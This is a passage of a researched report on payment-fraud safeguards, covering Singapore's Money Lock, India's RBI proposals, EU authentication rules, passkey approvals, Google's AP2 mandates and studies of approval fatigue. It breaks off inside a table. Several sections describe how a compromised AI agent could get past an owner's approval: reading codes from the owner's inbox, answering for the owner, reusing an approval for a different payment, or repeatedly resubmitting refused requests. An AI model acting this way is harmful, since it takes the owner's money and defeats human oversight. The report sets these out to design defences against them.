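Singapore's banks also offer Money Lock, which lets customers set aside savings that nobody can move through digital banking. By the end of June 2026, about 589,000 customers had locked nearly S$49 billion, an average of about S$83,000 each. Someone who takes over an account online can't reach this money, so Money Lock lowers B, the available balance in the loss formula.

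The take-up figures don't measure how many thefts Money Lock prevented. Customers who lock their savings may already be more careful than others, so a lower fraud rate among them wouldn't prove that the lock was responsible. A deceived owner can also unlock the money, although having to do so in person or at a cash machine would interrupt the scam.

Since July 2025, police in Singapore have been able to take the stronger step of ordering banks to restrict the account of a victim who still believes the scammer. They issued 18 orders in the first year, while about 13,600 victims transferred money to scammers themselves in the first half of 2026 alone. The orders may have saved some of those 18 people from large losses, but they are too few to affect the national total.

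### India's proposed one-hour hold

In April 2026 the Reserve Bank of India's *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* proposed a much broader hold, a one-hour wait for transfers above ₹10,000 by individuals and small firms. The customer's bank would set the money aside, and the customer could cancel for any reason. If the payment looked unusual, the bank could explain why and ask the customer to confirm it again. Payments to merchants, recurring payments and cheques would be exempt.

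The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) was responding to a rise in reported fraud, from 260,000 cases worth ₹5.5 billion in 2021 to 2.8 million worth ₹229 billion in 2025. The RBI says account takeover is now negligible and most cases involve customers who make the payment themselves.

Payments above ₹10,000 made up about 45% of reported fraud cases but 98.5% of their value. Applied to the 2025 totals, those shares give an average of roughly ₹179,000 for a case above the threshold and ₹2,200 for one below it. A hold could therefore exempt small payments and still cover nearly all of the money lost.

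The hold would cover 98.5% of losses but could prevent a far smaller share. If one victim in ten cancelled during the hour, and their losses were typical, it would prevent a little under 10% of losses by value. Fraudsters could also have victims split a large transfer into payments below the threshold, unless the bank limited the daily total.

A higher threshold might have been a better compromise. For a separate proposal, the RBI calculated that payments above ₹50,000 account for nearly 92% of fraud by value. Raising the hold's threshold from ₹10,000 to ₹50,000 would therefore have reduced the share of fraud value it covered by only about 6.5 percentage points. The inconvenience avoided would depend on how many legitimate payments fall between the two amounts, which fraud reports don't record.

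Customers could also have skipped the wait by approving a particular payment or payee in advance. The RBI acknowledged that fraudsters might persuade victims to do this. An hour's wait may also be too short to stop a "digital arrest", in which criminals pose as police and keep the victim under pressure by phone or video, sometimes for days. Business Standard's *Digital payments fraud safeguards must come with banks' accountability* (2026) cites more than 21,900 complaints about such scams between January and August 2026, with losses of over ₹6.47 billion, or an average of almost ₹300,000 per complaint.

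### What survived in the November draft

The RBI published draft rules on 23 November 2026, after receiving public comments on the April paper. The draft leaves out the one-hour hold, according to Business Standard's *RBI proposes greater customer control over digital payments to curb fraud* (2026).

| April proposal | November draft |
|---|---|
| One-hour hold on transfers above ₹10,000 | Dropped |
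| A trusted person approves transfers above ₹50,000, compulsory for customers aged 70 or over and those with disabilities | Voluntary for all customers, above an amount they choose |
| A ceiling, perhaps ₹2.5 million a year, on money entering an account without extra checks | Dropped |
| Controls that customers set themselves | Kept |

Customers would be able to limit each payment, the total to each recipient, and the daily total, both through each payment channel and across all channels. They could also turn off a channel completely or only at certain hours. These limits would override any higher limit set by the bank.

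Under the Reserve Bank of India's proposal, a trusted person would have one hour to approve a transfer, and the bank would cancel it if they didn't respond, according to Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026). This is safer than Singapore's hold when nobody is paying attention, because Singapore's banks release the payment by default. It also involves someone the scammer hasn't spent hours persuading. But the check wouldn't cover transfers through the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), India's instant payment system for phones, so a scammer may be able to avoid it by asking for a UPI payment.

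The draft also requires banks to offer a "stop switch" that blocks all new payments from the account. This helps customers stop a theft sooner after they notice it, especially if the thief is using several channels. The switch doesn't cancel existing recurring payments. If an attacker has already set one up, the customer has to find and cancel it separately, much as a crypto owner has to revoke standing approvals.

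The RBI avoids delaying everyone's payments by making these controls optional, but people who don't expect to be defrauded may never turn them on. The trusted-person check might have been most useful to older customers who wouldn't turn it on themselves.

The proposed controls have no results yet. MK's *RBI draft* gives 1 July 2027 as the proposed start date, with comments open until 14 December 2026. A broader definition of bank negligence would apply six months earlier, from 1 January 2027. Banks that expect to pay for more fraud may start blocking more payments before customers get the new controls.

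Changes in reporting will complicate the comparison further. In June, the Reserve Bank of India's *RBI Issues Amendment Directions* (2026) announced new rules on customers' liability, including compensation for small frauds. Victims who can get money back have more reason to report a fraud, so the number of reported cases could rise even if fraud doesn't. The value of reported fraud had also levelled off before any of these measures, growing by only 0.4% in 2025 after tripling in 2024. A fall in 2027 may therefore not be due to the new controls.

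### Britain and Sweden

In Britain, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 let a bank delay an outgoing payment if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that fraud or dishonesty led to it. The Reserve Bank of India gives the maximum delay as 72 hours, or roughly three business days, but this is a foreign regulator's summary and may not match the exact deadline in the regulations. The bank must tell the customer about the delay and the reason for it, and can use the time to contact the recipient's bank or the police.

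This power arrived in the same year as compulsory refunds for many victims of APP fraud. The 21% fall in the value of APP scams that Frontier Economics found after October 2024 could therefore reflect either change, or both. The two changes probably reinforce each other, because a bank that has to refund a victim has more reason to delay a suspicious payment. The prospect of a refund may also encourage more victims to report scams, in which case the true fall was larger than the recorded one.

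In May 2024, Sweden's banking association announced a package that included cooling-off periods, extra confirmation for new payees and limits on unusually large payments. Each bank designs its own version, so researchers could compare fraud at banks with longer and shorter waits, as long as they accounted for differences between the banks' customers.

### A better comparison

Comparing customers just above and just below Singapore's S$50,000 threshold is a better test of a hold than comparing national totals, which also reflect everything else that changed in the same year. Both groups of customers saw the same public campaigns and received the same scam calls, but only those above the threshold had the new hold.

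If losses fell by 30% in accounts with S$50,000 to S$60,000 and by 20% in accounts with S$40,000 to S$50,000, the extra ten percentage points would be a reasonable first estimate of the hold's effect. Researchers should group accounts by the balance they held before the banks announced the rule, since some customers may have split their savings afterwards to avoid delays. They should also count cash withdrawals, or they will miss victims who handed over cash after the bank held their transfer.

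Cryptocurrency exchanges could run a similar test with new withdrawal addresses. An exchange that lets customers choose whether to have a waiting period could introduce it for a random half of new accounts, then compare thefts in the two halves. Without an experiment, it could count how many addresses customers deleted during the wait and how many of those they said they hadn't added. Deletions alone would overstate the thefts prevented, because some customers would delete an address they had mistyped.

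Singapore's figures on crypto losses are a poor substitute. Losses fell by 43%, from S$114.9 million in the first half of 2025 to S$65.5 million in the first half of 2026, and the police suggest that a new tracing team and public education may have helped. But the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* (2025) originally put the 2025 figure at S$81.6 million, and the fall is only 20% if the figures are compared as first published.

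The figures also cover only cryptocurrency that left a victim's own account or wallet. If a victim sends money from a bank to a fake crypto platform, the police count it as a scam loss but not as a crypto loss. MAS is still working with crypto companies on safeguards for customers' accounts, so we can't infer much from the decline about how well holds or allowlists at exchanges work.

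## Step-up authentication and what an approval must prove

Limits, allowlists and holds apply to a payment no matter who requested it. Step-up authentication requires extra proof that the owner wants the payment. This proof is reliable only if a compromised agent can't supply it and can't use it for a different payment. Banks often score each payment's risk to decide when to require the proof, but it must meet both conditions whenever they require it.

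### Factors and independence

An authentication factor is evidence of who a customer is. It can be something they know, such as a PIN, something they have, such as a phone, or something about their body, such as a fingerprint. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets the technical standards for strong customer authentication, the European two-factor rule.

A second factor adds little if anyone who gets the first also gets the second. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) gives the example of a password and a one-time code typed into the same fake web page. The thief gets both at once, so they work as a single factor against that attack. Under the European standards, banks must therefore ensure that a breach of one factor doesn't make the others less reliable.

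If the owner connects an agent to the mailbox where the bank sends codes, the agent can similarly reduce two factors to one. If compromised, it can approve its own payments, just as it can confirm a change to an exchange's allowlist by email. The bank receives a correct password and a correct code, but neither is evidence that the owner agreed to the payment or even knew about it.

| How the owner approves | Can a compromised agent get around it? |
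|---|---|
| Typing "yes" in a chat that the agent can write to | Yes, by answering for the owner |
| A code sent to an inbox the agent can read | Yes, by reading the code |
| A code from an app whose secret is on the agent's computer | Yes, if the agent can read the secret |
| A code from the owner's phone, typed into a page the agent controls | Yes, by using the code for another payment, unless the bank ties it to one |
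| A fingerprint on a phone the agent can't operate, for one specific payment | Only by getting the owner to approve the wrong payment |

Many people bank and approve payments on the same phone, and the European standards allow this if the bank takes precautions, such as running the approval in a separate secure part of the phone. But if the owner also lets an agent operate the phone, tapping "approve" no longer shows that a person was there. A fingerprint is better because the agent can't provide one, but the agent can still choose when the request appears and what the owner sees just before it.

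### Tying an approval to one payment

A code from an independent device can still be misused. An agent might ask its owner to approve a €20 grocery order, then use the code for a €2,000 transfer to someone else. The European standards address this with a rule called dynamic linking. For a remote electronic payment:

1. The bank makes the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
2. The approval code is specific to that amount and that payee.
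3. The bank accepts the code only for the original amount and payee.
4. If either changes, the code becomes invalid.

The bank also accepts each code only once, and has to protect the displayed information from tampering throughout the process.

Banks can choose how to do this. The regulation's introductory text, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018), mentions one-time passwords and digital signatures as options. The EBA has clarified that the payer's own device doesn't have to compute the code.

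Dynamic linking ties an approval only to the amount and the payee. If an agent books a €180 flight for the wrong day, the approval remains valid because the amount and the airline are correct. The rule for batches is looser, since the authentication code has to match only the total amount and the list of payees. If an owner approves a €3,000 batch with €2,900 for the landlord and €100 for a new seller, swapping the two amounts would not invalidate the approval. An owner who approves an agent's payments in batches should therefore use software that fixes each amount separately.

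The European Union is replacing the law behind these standards. Negotiators reached a political agreement in November 2025, and the Council published compromise texts in April 2026, according to HSF Kramer's *The new EU payments rulebook*. The technical details may change, but an agent's owner will still need each approval to be tied to a single payment, whatever the new rules require.

### A passkey approval, step by step

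A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys that can replace a password. The private key stays on the owner's device, which uses it to sign messages after the owner provides a fingerprint or PIN. The service the owner is using has only the public key, which can check signatures but can't create them.

Kodathala and colleagues describe how a passkey can approve a single action. For a rent payment of $1,800, it could work as follows:

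1. The agent sends the request to a payment service on a separate computer that the agent can't control. The service saves the amount, the landlord's full account number and every other detail that affects the payment.
2. The service computes a digest of the saved request. This is a short string that works like a fingerprint of the data, since changing even one digit of the amount produces a different digest.
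3. The service displays the amount and payee on the owner's phone. It takes them from the saved request, and clearly labels any explanation from the agent as the agent's own.
4. The owner reads the details and unlocks the passkey. The phone signs a message tied to the digest, to a random number for this approval alone, and to the service's web address.
5. The service checks the signature with the public key, and confirms that the approval hasn't expired and that nobody has used it before.
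6. The service marks the approval as used and makes the saved payment.

If the agent changes the account number after the third step, that creates a new request with a new digest, which the owner's signature doesn't match. If the agent submits the same approval twice, the service rejects the second attempt. The service should also check with the bank before retrying a payment whose outcome is unclear, or it could pay the rent twice on one approval.

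When the owner approves with a passkey, the phone signs the digest but doesn't translate it back into an amount and a name, so the owner sees only what the page shows. A valid signature therefore proves that someone unlocked the owner's passkey for this request, but not that the page described the request correctly.

### The Bybit theft

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost more than $1.4 billion on 21 February 2025 because its signers approved a different transaction from the one their screens displayed. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) calls this the largest cryptocurrency theft ever recorded. Bybit was moving funds out of an offline wallet, which required at least three people to sign, and prepared these transfers with an outside service, Safe{Wallet}. Attackers had compromised Safe{Wallet} and altered what the signers saw.

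According to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, the signers of a transfer that looked routine didn't check its full details on their hardware wallet, a separate device that stores the keys. Their signatures were genuine and applied to one exact transaction, as they should, but the signers had meant to approve a different one.

Three signatures gave much less protection than three independent checks would have. If three people each miss a bad transaction one time in five, and they check independently, all three will miss it in only 0.8% of cases. But if they all rely on the same false display, adding a fourth or fifth signer who reads it too won't help. Independent sources of information therefore matter as much as independent authentication factors.

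If an owner approves an agent's payments in an app made by the agent's provider, a breach at the provider could affect both the agent and the approval screen. For large amounts, it's safer to read the payee and amount on a device that gets its software from another company. The device also has to show them in a readable form, because an owner can easily approve a long string of characters without understanding it, which makes the approval nearly useless as a check.

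### Signed mandates for purchases by agents

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed approvals of this kind for shopping. Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops authentication standards. The current version adds support for purchases made while the owner is away.

An approval in AP2 is called a mandate, and each purchase needs two. The checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy these particular items. The payment mandate shows the company holding the owner's payment details, and the others handling the payment, that the agent may pay for them. Both contain a digest of the same merchant-signed checkout, so an agent can't combine an approval for one basket with a payment for another. This is stricter than dynamic linking. If the checkout lists a flight's date, a booking for another day needs a new approval.

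The owner approves the mandates on what AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls a trusted surface, such as a screen that shows the details and asks for a fingerprint. It must run on ordinary, predictable code. No language model may handle any of its communication or processing, because a model could misdescribe the purchase or follow an instruction planted in a product page.

| | Owner present | Owner absent |
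|---|---|---|
| What the owner approves | The final basket and payment | Conditions that a later purchase must meet |
| Who signs the final purchase | The owner, through the trusted surface | The agent, with its own key |
| What the merchant checks | That the basket matches the approval | That the basket also meets the owner's conditions |
| What a compromised agent could buy | Only what the owner approved on the screen | Anything that meets the conditions |

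In the second case, the owner signs an "open" mandate, for instance to buy one pair of running shoes for at most $120 by Friday. The mandate contains the agent's public key, so another program can't use it without the matching private key. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry the task allows. When the agent finds a pair, it signs a "closed" mandate for that exact purchase and submits both mandates. If the merchant or the payment company can't resolve one of the conditions, it can return an error that brings the owner back to approve the final basket, as AP2's *Flow Examples* describes.

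An open mandate is therefore a limit and sometimes an allowlist, signed in advance. How well it protects the owner depends on how narrow its conditions are. Under the shoe mandate, a compromised agent could still spend $120 on a pair in the wrong size from an unreliable shop. A mandate to "buy what the household needs, up to $2,000" would protect the owner little better than an ordinary cap.

AP2 forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. This rule is meant to stop one approval from paying for several baskets. A compromised agent might ignore it, so someone outside the agent, most naturally the company that issues the payment credential, has to track which mandates have already led to a purchase.

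AP2 also allows the agent's provider to sign mandates with its own key instead of one belonging to the owner. The owner then doesn't need to set up a key, but the signature shows only that the provider claims the owner agreed. If someone breaks into the provider's systems, or the owner disputes what they approved, that claim is weaker evidence than a signature from the owner's own device.

PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) notes that merchants, card issuers and networks don't routinely exchange details of what a consumer authorised an agent to do. EMVCo, the technical body behind the chip-card standards, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for comments. Until issuers receive these details, a bank that sees a $120 card payment can't tell what the consumer asked the agent to buy, or whether they asked for a purchase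 at all.

### Magentic-UI's three kinds of action

Agents do many things besides paying, and a signed mandate for every click would make them unusable. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe how a research prototype from Microsoft decides when to ask. The developer puts each type of action into one of three groups:

- **Always irreversible**, such as uploading a file. The software asks the user.
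- **Never irreversible**, such as scrolling down a page. The software goes ahead.
- **Maybe irreversible**, such as clicking a button. A language model looks at the proposed action and decides whether the user needs to approve it.

The middle group is necessary because the same click can open a menu or place an order. It's also the weakest part of the design, since a model that misreads a page could let an order through. A fixed rule in the wallet or bank is a safer backstop for payments because it applies even when the agent's software classifies a click as harmless.

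Magentic-UI asks the user to approve or disapprove an action but doesn't require a fingerprint or code. That is enough to catch a mistake while the user is at the computer, but it isn't strong evidence of who approved the action. An agent that can send large payments therefore also needs an authentication step.

Mozannar and colleagues also tried the prototype with 12 people, who supervised three tasks at once, including a pizza order. Half of them thought the agent didn't need permission to add an item to the shopping basket, because the risk was low. But participants wanted to approve payments, emails and subscriptions. Some wanted a third answer besides yes and no, so they could tell the agent what to change. This would be useful for payments too, as long as a changed payment goes back to the owner as a new request.

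### How often people approve bad requests

An accurate screen doesn't help an owner who approves without reading it. Meta's executives worried that Muse's users might start confirming by reflex, a problem known as approval fatigue. The best figures on approval fatigue so far come from programmers.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. They reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, which suggests that they read plans more closely than permission requests, but they may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

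In a more informative experiment by Anthropic, a research company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but testers who reached 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers from the start. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, so they weren't risking their own files or money. Anthropic published these results to promote an automated reviewer that replaces most manual approvals, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

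People did better in a shorter test with plainer requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of these extra actions.

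Participants approved 88% of requests to call the airport and confirm a flight, 35% of requests to buy $12 travel insurance, and 21% of requests to post publicly about the trip. Excluding the phone call, which many people would consider helpful, the overall approval rate falls to 32%.

The two tests differ in ways that could explain much of the gap. Yan's participants saw only 18 requests, all in everyday language, and more than a third of the requests went beyond the task. Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among routine ones. An agent's payment requests are as easy to read as Yan's, but almost all of them will be legitimate, as in Anthropic's test. An owner might therefore catch more than 13.6% of bad payments, but probably shouldn't count on catching 60%.

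Reports of actual damage also show that user review can fail when requests are frequent or hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported cases of agents damaging users' files. In 80 of the 105, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, including a few of those 80, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. The study covers only reported damage, so it can't show how often careful review prevented it.

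Approval fatigue can also mislead software that learns from past decisions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that people may keep approving out of habit, tiredness or a need to keep working, rather than because they trust the agent more. A wallet might stop asking about a type of payment after the owner has approved it 30 times, even though the owner may have approved those payments only because they were in a hurry.

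### Fewer requests and clearer ones

The obvious way to reduce approval fatigue is to ask for approval less often. In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, Huang and Zhou (2026) describe a three-stage "approval gate" in which software first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and asks a person only about the rest.

Yan's experiment tested two ways of reducing the number of requests. In one group, a language model decided which actions needed approval. In the other, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

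| | Asked about every action | A model chose what to ask | Participants set rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Extra actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

Fewer requests didn't lead to better decisions. Participants who set rules saw 39% fewer requests than those who decided on everything, but they blocked fewer of the extra actions. After statistical adjustment, the difference in blocking rates was about 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group later, outside the original random assignment, so the comparison is imperfect.

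Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, when they approved two-thirds of the extra actions they saw. Setting rules may have made them feel that someone had already checked, but the experiment can't confirm this. The 16 "never" rules blocked every action they covered. An owner who is sure that an agent should never buy gift cards or send money abroad should therefore block these payments outright instead of relying on refusing them when asked.

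An automated reviewer can do some of the checking. In Anthropic's experiment, its reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers had refused only six of the 116 it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the rate only to 89.6%. A person may contribute more when approving payments, because the owner knows things that a reviewer doesn't, such as whether they owe a plumber $900. The reviewer also can't provide the owner's consent, however accurate it is.

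Clearer requests may help as much as fewer ones. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models as approvers. The models caught 98% of bad requests when trusted software wrote the description and 30% when the agent wrote it. With the trusted description, they also refused 16% of harmless near misses. People may respond differently, but they need accurate information just as much. Like a notice about a held payment, a request should put anything unusual first.

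Batching lets the owner deal with several requests at once. Two of Magentic-UI's test users said they would rather answer several clarifying questions in one interruption than have them spread out. An agent that pays twelve suppliers could present all the payments at 5 p.m. instead of interrupting its owner twelve times. However, the owner may approve the whole list after reading only the first few lines. The software can reduce this risk by listing new payees and unusually large amounts at the top and requiring a separate approval for each of them.

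Finally, the owner needs a limit on how often the agent can ask for approval. Suppose an owner refuses a bad request 60% of the time, and a compromised agent can resubmit it in different words. If each decision is independent, the chance that the owner approves it at least once is 40% with one attempt, 78% with three and 92% with five. Fatigue would make the owner more likely to approve later attempts.

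Kodathala and colleagues recommend merging duplicate requests, capping the number awaiting approval and locking out an agent after repeated refusals. In this example, a lockout after the first refusal would keep an attacker's chance of success at 40%, but it would also stop the agent whenever the owner rejected an ordinary purchase over its price. For most owners, blocking further requests for the refused payee until the next day and freezing the agent after a second refusal would be more practical. An attacker with several accounts could then make two attempts, and at least one would succeed 64% of the time, so large payments also need a hold or an allowlist.

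## Risk-based authentication and the record of authentication against fraud

With risk-based authentication, a bank asks for extra proof only when a payment looks risky. Its software scores each payment, and the bank uses the score to decide whether to approve the payment, ask the customer to confirm it, or refuse it. Federal Reserve governor Christopher Waller said in a speech covered by Auto Remarketing's *Fed's Waller highlights why, 'It is an exciting time'* that payment firms have used machine learning to detect fraud since the early 1990s. The scores depend heavily on how people normally behave, which causes problems when an AI agent makes the payment.

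### How a payment gets its score

The software checks the device, its location, the amount, the time, and whether the account has paid this payee before. It compares these with the customer's earlier payments and with past frauds. A simple method estimates how many times more common each warning sign is in fraudulent payments than in legitimate ones, then multiplies these ratios.

Suppose 3 in 100,000 transfers are fraudulent, and someone tries to send €4,000 to a new payee at 3 a.m. from an unfamiliar phone abroad. The table uses invented multipliers.

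| Warning sign | Times more common in fraud | Chance of fraud so far |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0.003% |
| New payee | 10 | 0.03% |
| Unfamiliar phone | 20 | 0.6% |
| Foreign location | 5 | 2.9% |
| Unusually large amount | 4 | 10.7% |
| Unusual hour | 2 | 19.4% |

Each sign multiplies the odds of fraud (the number of fraudulent payments for each honest one), so the percentages in the last rows grow more slowly than the multipliers.

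The bank then sets two thresholds. It might approve payments with a chance of fraud below 0.1%, refuse those above 10%, and challenge the rest. It would approve a transfer to a new payee from the customer's usual phone, but challenge the same transfer from an unfamiliar phone. It would refuse the 3 a.m. payment, although about four in five payments like it would be legitimate.

Multiplying also assumes that the signs occur independently, and they often don't. A customer on holiday may pay a new hotel from abroad at an odd hour, so three signs appear for one harmless reason. More complex models learn such combinations from past payments, but they still need enough examples of fraud.

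### Europe's exemption for low-risk payments

European banks have less freedom to choose when to ask for proof of identity, because strong customer authentication (SCA) is the default for electronic payments. The transaction risk analysis exemption lets a payment provider skip SCA for remote payments, such as online purchases, that its software classifies as low-risk.

The European technical standards require the software to check each payment in real time for abnormal spending, an unusual device, signs of malicious software, known fraud patterns, and suspicious locations. The provider also has to keep its own fraud rate at or below a ceiling, which is stricter for larger payments:

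| Largest payment without SCA | Ceiling for remote card payments | Ceiling for remote credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The provider calculates its rate over 90 days, dividing the value of fraudulent remote payments of that type by the value of all its remote payments of that type, including those that customers authenticated. A provider with a card fraud rate of 0.05% can skip SCA for a low-risk card payment of €200, but not for one of €400. If its rate stays above a ceiling for two consecutive quarters, it must stop using the exemption for payments of that size.

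Remote payments with European cards had a fraud rate of 0.091% by value in 2024, according to the EBA and ECB. A provider with that rate could use the risk-based exemption from strong customer authentication (SCA) only for payments up to €100. For remote credit transfers, the rate was about 0.001%, well below the strictest fraud-rate ceiling for the exemption. Banks still rarely use the exemption for transfers, which the EBA and ECB think may reflect caution. Providers have a reason to be cautious because they are liable for unauthorised payments if they skip SCA.

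Providers use the exemption much more for cards, where it covered about 29% of the remote payments made without SCA in 2024. Payments under this exemption had a fraud rate of about 0.09% in the first half of the year and 0.08% in the second, close to the average for all remote card payments. Although that seems high for payments selected as low-risk, the rate might have been much higher if providers had skipped SCA at random, because a thief who gets past the score doesn't face a second check.

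This exemption is harder to justify for electronic money. Remote payments that skipped SCA under it had a fraud rate of 0.142%, about eight times the rate for all electronic money payments. Either the risk scores were poor, or thieves learned which payments would be exempted.

The exemption limits only the size of each payment, so an agent's owner still needs a daily cap in case an attacker splits a theft into small payments.

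### One correct challenge in 418

As with payee name checks, most alarms are false, even when the score is accurate. In 2024, about 30 in every million remote credit transfers were fraudulent. Suppose a score catches 80% of frauds and wrongly flags 1% of honest payments. Out of a million transfers, the bank would challenge 24 fraudulent ones and about 10,000 honest ones, so only about one challenge in 418 would involve a fraud.

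A better score could catch more frauds or raise fewer false alarms, but reducing false alarms helps far more. Even if the score caught all 30 frauds, one challenge in 334 would be for a fraudulent payment if it still flagged 1% of honest payments. The next table keeps the detection rate at 80% and changes only the share of honest payments flagged.

| Honest payments flagged | Honest payers challenged | Frauds challenged | Challenges that are right |
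|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 24 | 1 in 418 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 24 | 1 in 43 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 24 | 1 in 5 |

Challenges can be worthwhile even when few of the challenged payments are fraudulent. The average fraudulent credit transfer in 2024 was €2,155, so the 24 frauds would be worth about €52,000, or roughly €5 per challenge. A two-second fingerprint check is probably worth it if it stops the fraud. A phone call from bank staff would probably cost more than €5, so the bank should keep calls for the few payments with the highest scores.

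The real hit rate may be higher than in this example. The 0.003% includes only frauds that got through the banks' existing checks, whereas the software also screens attempts that those checks stop. But even with ten times as many frauds to catch, only about one challenge in 43 would be for an actual fraud attempt.

### Fraud with and without strong authentication

The EBA and ECB's figures for 2024 show payments with and without SCA separately. The last column covers payments within the European Economic Area (EEA), where providers must either apply SCA or have a valid reason not to.

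| Type of payment | Share with SCA, by value | Share with SCA, by number | Fraud rate without SCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | 64% | 40% | Twice as high as with SCA |
| Electronic money | 70% | 38% | Higher than with SCA |
| Credit transfers | 77% | 71% | Lower than with SCA |

For cards, the rate was twice as high by both value and number. When the merchant's payment provider was outside the EEA, it was three times as high by value and four times as high by number. These figures fit the usual view that a second factor makes stolen card details less useful.

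The EBA and ECB attribute the higher fraud rate among authenticated credit transfers, compared with unauthenticated ones, to how banks use SCA. Banks typically apply it to larger or riskier transfers and exempt safer ones, such as transfers between a customer's own accounts at the same bank.

Suppose a bank handles a million transfers and requires SCA for the riskiest 200,000, which include 100 attempted frauds. SCA stops 80 of them, so 20 succeed, a fraud rate of 0.01%. The other 800,000 transfers include 16 frauds, a rate of 0.002%. The authenticated transfers have five times the fraud rate of the others, even though authentication stops four out of five attempts.

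### Why the card figures aren't proof either

The card comparison has a similar weakness, although the result looks more sensible. Most card payments without SCA are contactless payments in shops, where the fraud rate rounds to zero. The rate is much higher for online payments without SCA, between 0.01% and 0.17% depending on why SCA was skipped. The group with SCA also includes chip and PIN purchases in shops. The true effect of SCA on online purchases could therefore be larger or smaller than a factor of two.

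In the best-known comparison, card fraud rates were about 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the EEA than for domestic payments, which the EBA (2025) links to SCA not being legally required there. But card payments outside the EEA had substantially higher fraud rates even when the customer used SCA, so something else must explain part of the gap, perhaps the kinds of merchants involved or where thieves prefer to spend.

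Misreported data adds to the uncertainty. Providers classed 26% of remote card payments without SCA as outside the scope of the rule. The EBA and ECB consider this share high and want to know whether providers are applying the rule correctly.

A provider could measure SCA's effect on fraud directly by requiring it for a random half of the small online card payments that qualify for an exemption. By number, about 0.068% of remote card payments were fraudulent in 2024, so a group of 100,000 would contain roughly 68 frauds. If SCA halved that number, the difference would probably be visible. The same test on credit transfers would need many more payments, since 100,000 transfers would include only about three frauds.

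### Customers who approve the fraud themselves

SCA has a more basic limit for credit transfers, because fraudsters now get most of the money by persuading customers to send it. The share of fraud that involved manipulated payers rose from 65% to 74% by value between 2023 and 2024, and from 55% to 71% by number.

These customers have the right phone and fingerprint, so they will usually pass a challenge. Dynamic linking doesn't help if the customer means to pay that amount to that payee. In the earlier example, if the score catches both kinds of fraud equally well, about 17 of the 24 flagged frauds would involve manipulated payers and seven would be thefts. If the challenge stopped only the thefts, the bank would issue about 1,430 challenges for each fraud it prevented.

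A challenge can still help a manipulated payer if it includes new information, such as a warning that several other customers have reported the payee. The bank could also hold the payment or have someone call the payer. In those cases, the bank uses the score to find the payment, and the warning, hold or call provides the protection.

Customers bore about 85% of fraud losses on credit transfers in 2024, compared with 38% for cards, so an owner who mistakenly approves an agent's bank transfer may not get the money back from the bank.

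### Earlier studies of account hijacking

Research on stolen accounts gives more direct evidence of what authentication stops. In *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, Doerfler, Thomas and colleagues (2019) studied over 350,000 real attempts to hijack Google accounts. Google asked for more than the password when a login looked suspicious.

Challenges that required the user's device stopped every automated attack and over 94% of attacks that began with phishing. Asking users something they should know, such as where they last signed in, stopped as few as 10% of the phishing attacks, probably because a phisher can ask for the answer along with the password.

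Real users also struggled with the challenges. In a sample of 1.2 million, 52% failed to sign in when challenged, although 97% got in within a short time. If the 10,000 honest payers in the earlier example had the same difficulty, about 300 would still be unable to pay after that time, compared with the 24 frauds the bank caught. This estimate is probably pessimistic, because approving a payment with a fingerprint is usually easier than recovering an account.

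In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023), Meyer, Romero and colleagues at Microsoft examined business accounts with suspicious activity. They estimated that a second factor reduced the risk of a break-in by 99.22% overall, and by 98.56% for accounts whose passwords had leaked. At the latter rate, a second factor would prevent all but about 14 of every 1,000 break-ins.

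The Microsoft estimate is less certain than its decimal places suggest, because the second factor could not be assigned at random. Organisations that turn one on may also train their staff better and close old accounts sooner. Both companies also had an interest in showing that their protections work, though they had far better data than outside researchers could get.

Both studies measured how often an attacker could get into an account without the owner's second factor, so their results don't apply to a compromised agent that can read its owner's codes. Neither study tested whether a person would approve a harmful payment.

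### Why agents confuse the score

The table shows why the usual signals do little to distinguish an agent working normally, which can look suspicious, from one controlled by an attacker, which can look normal.

| Signal | Agent working normally | Compromised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Device | A remote server or the owner's own browser | The same one |
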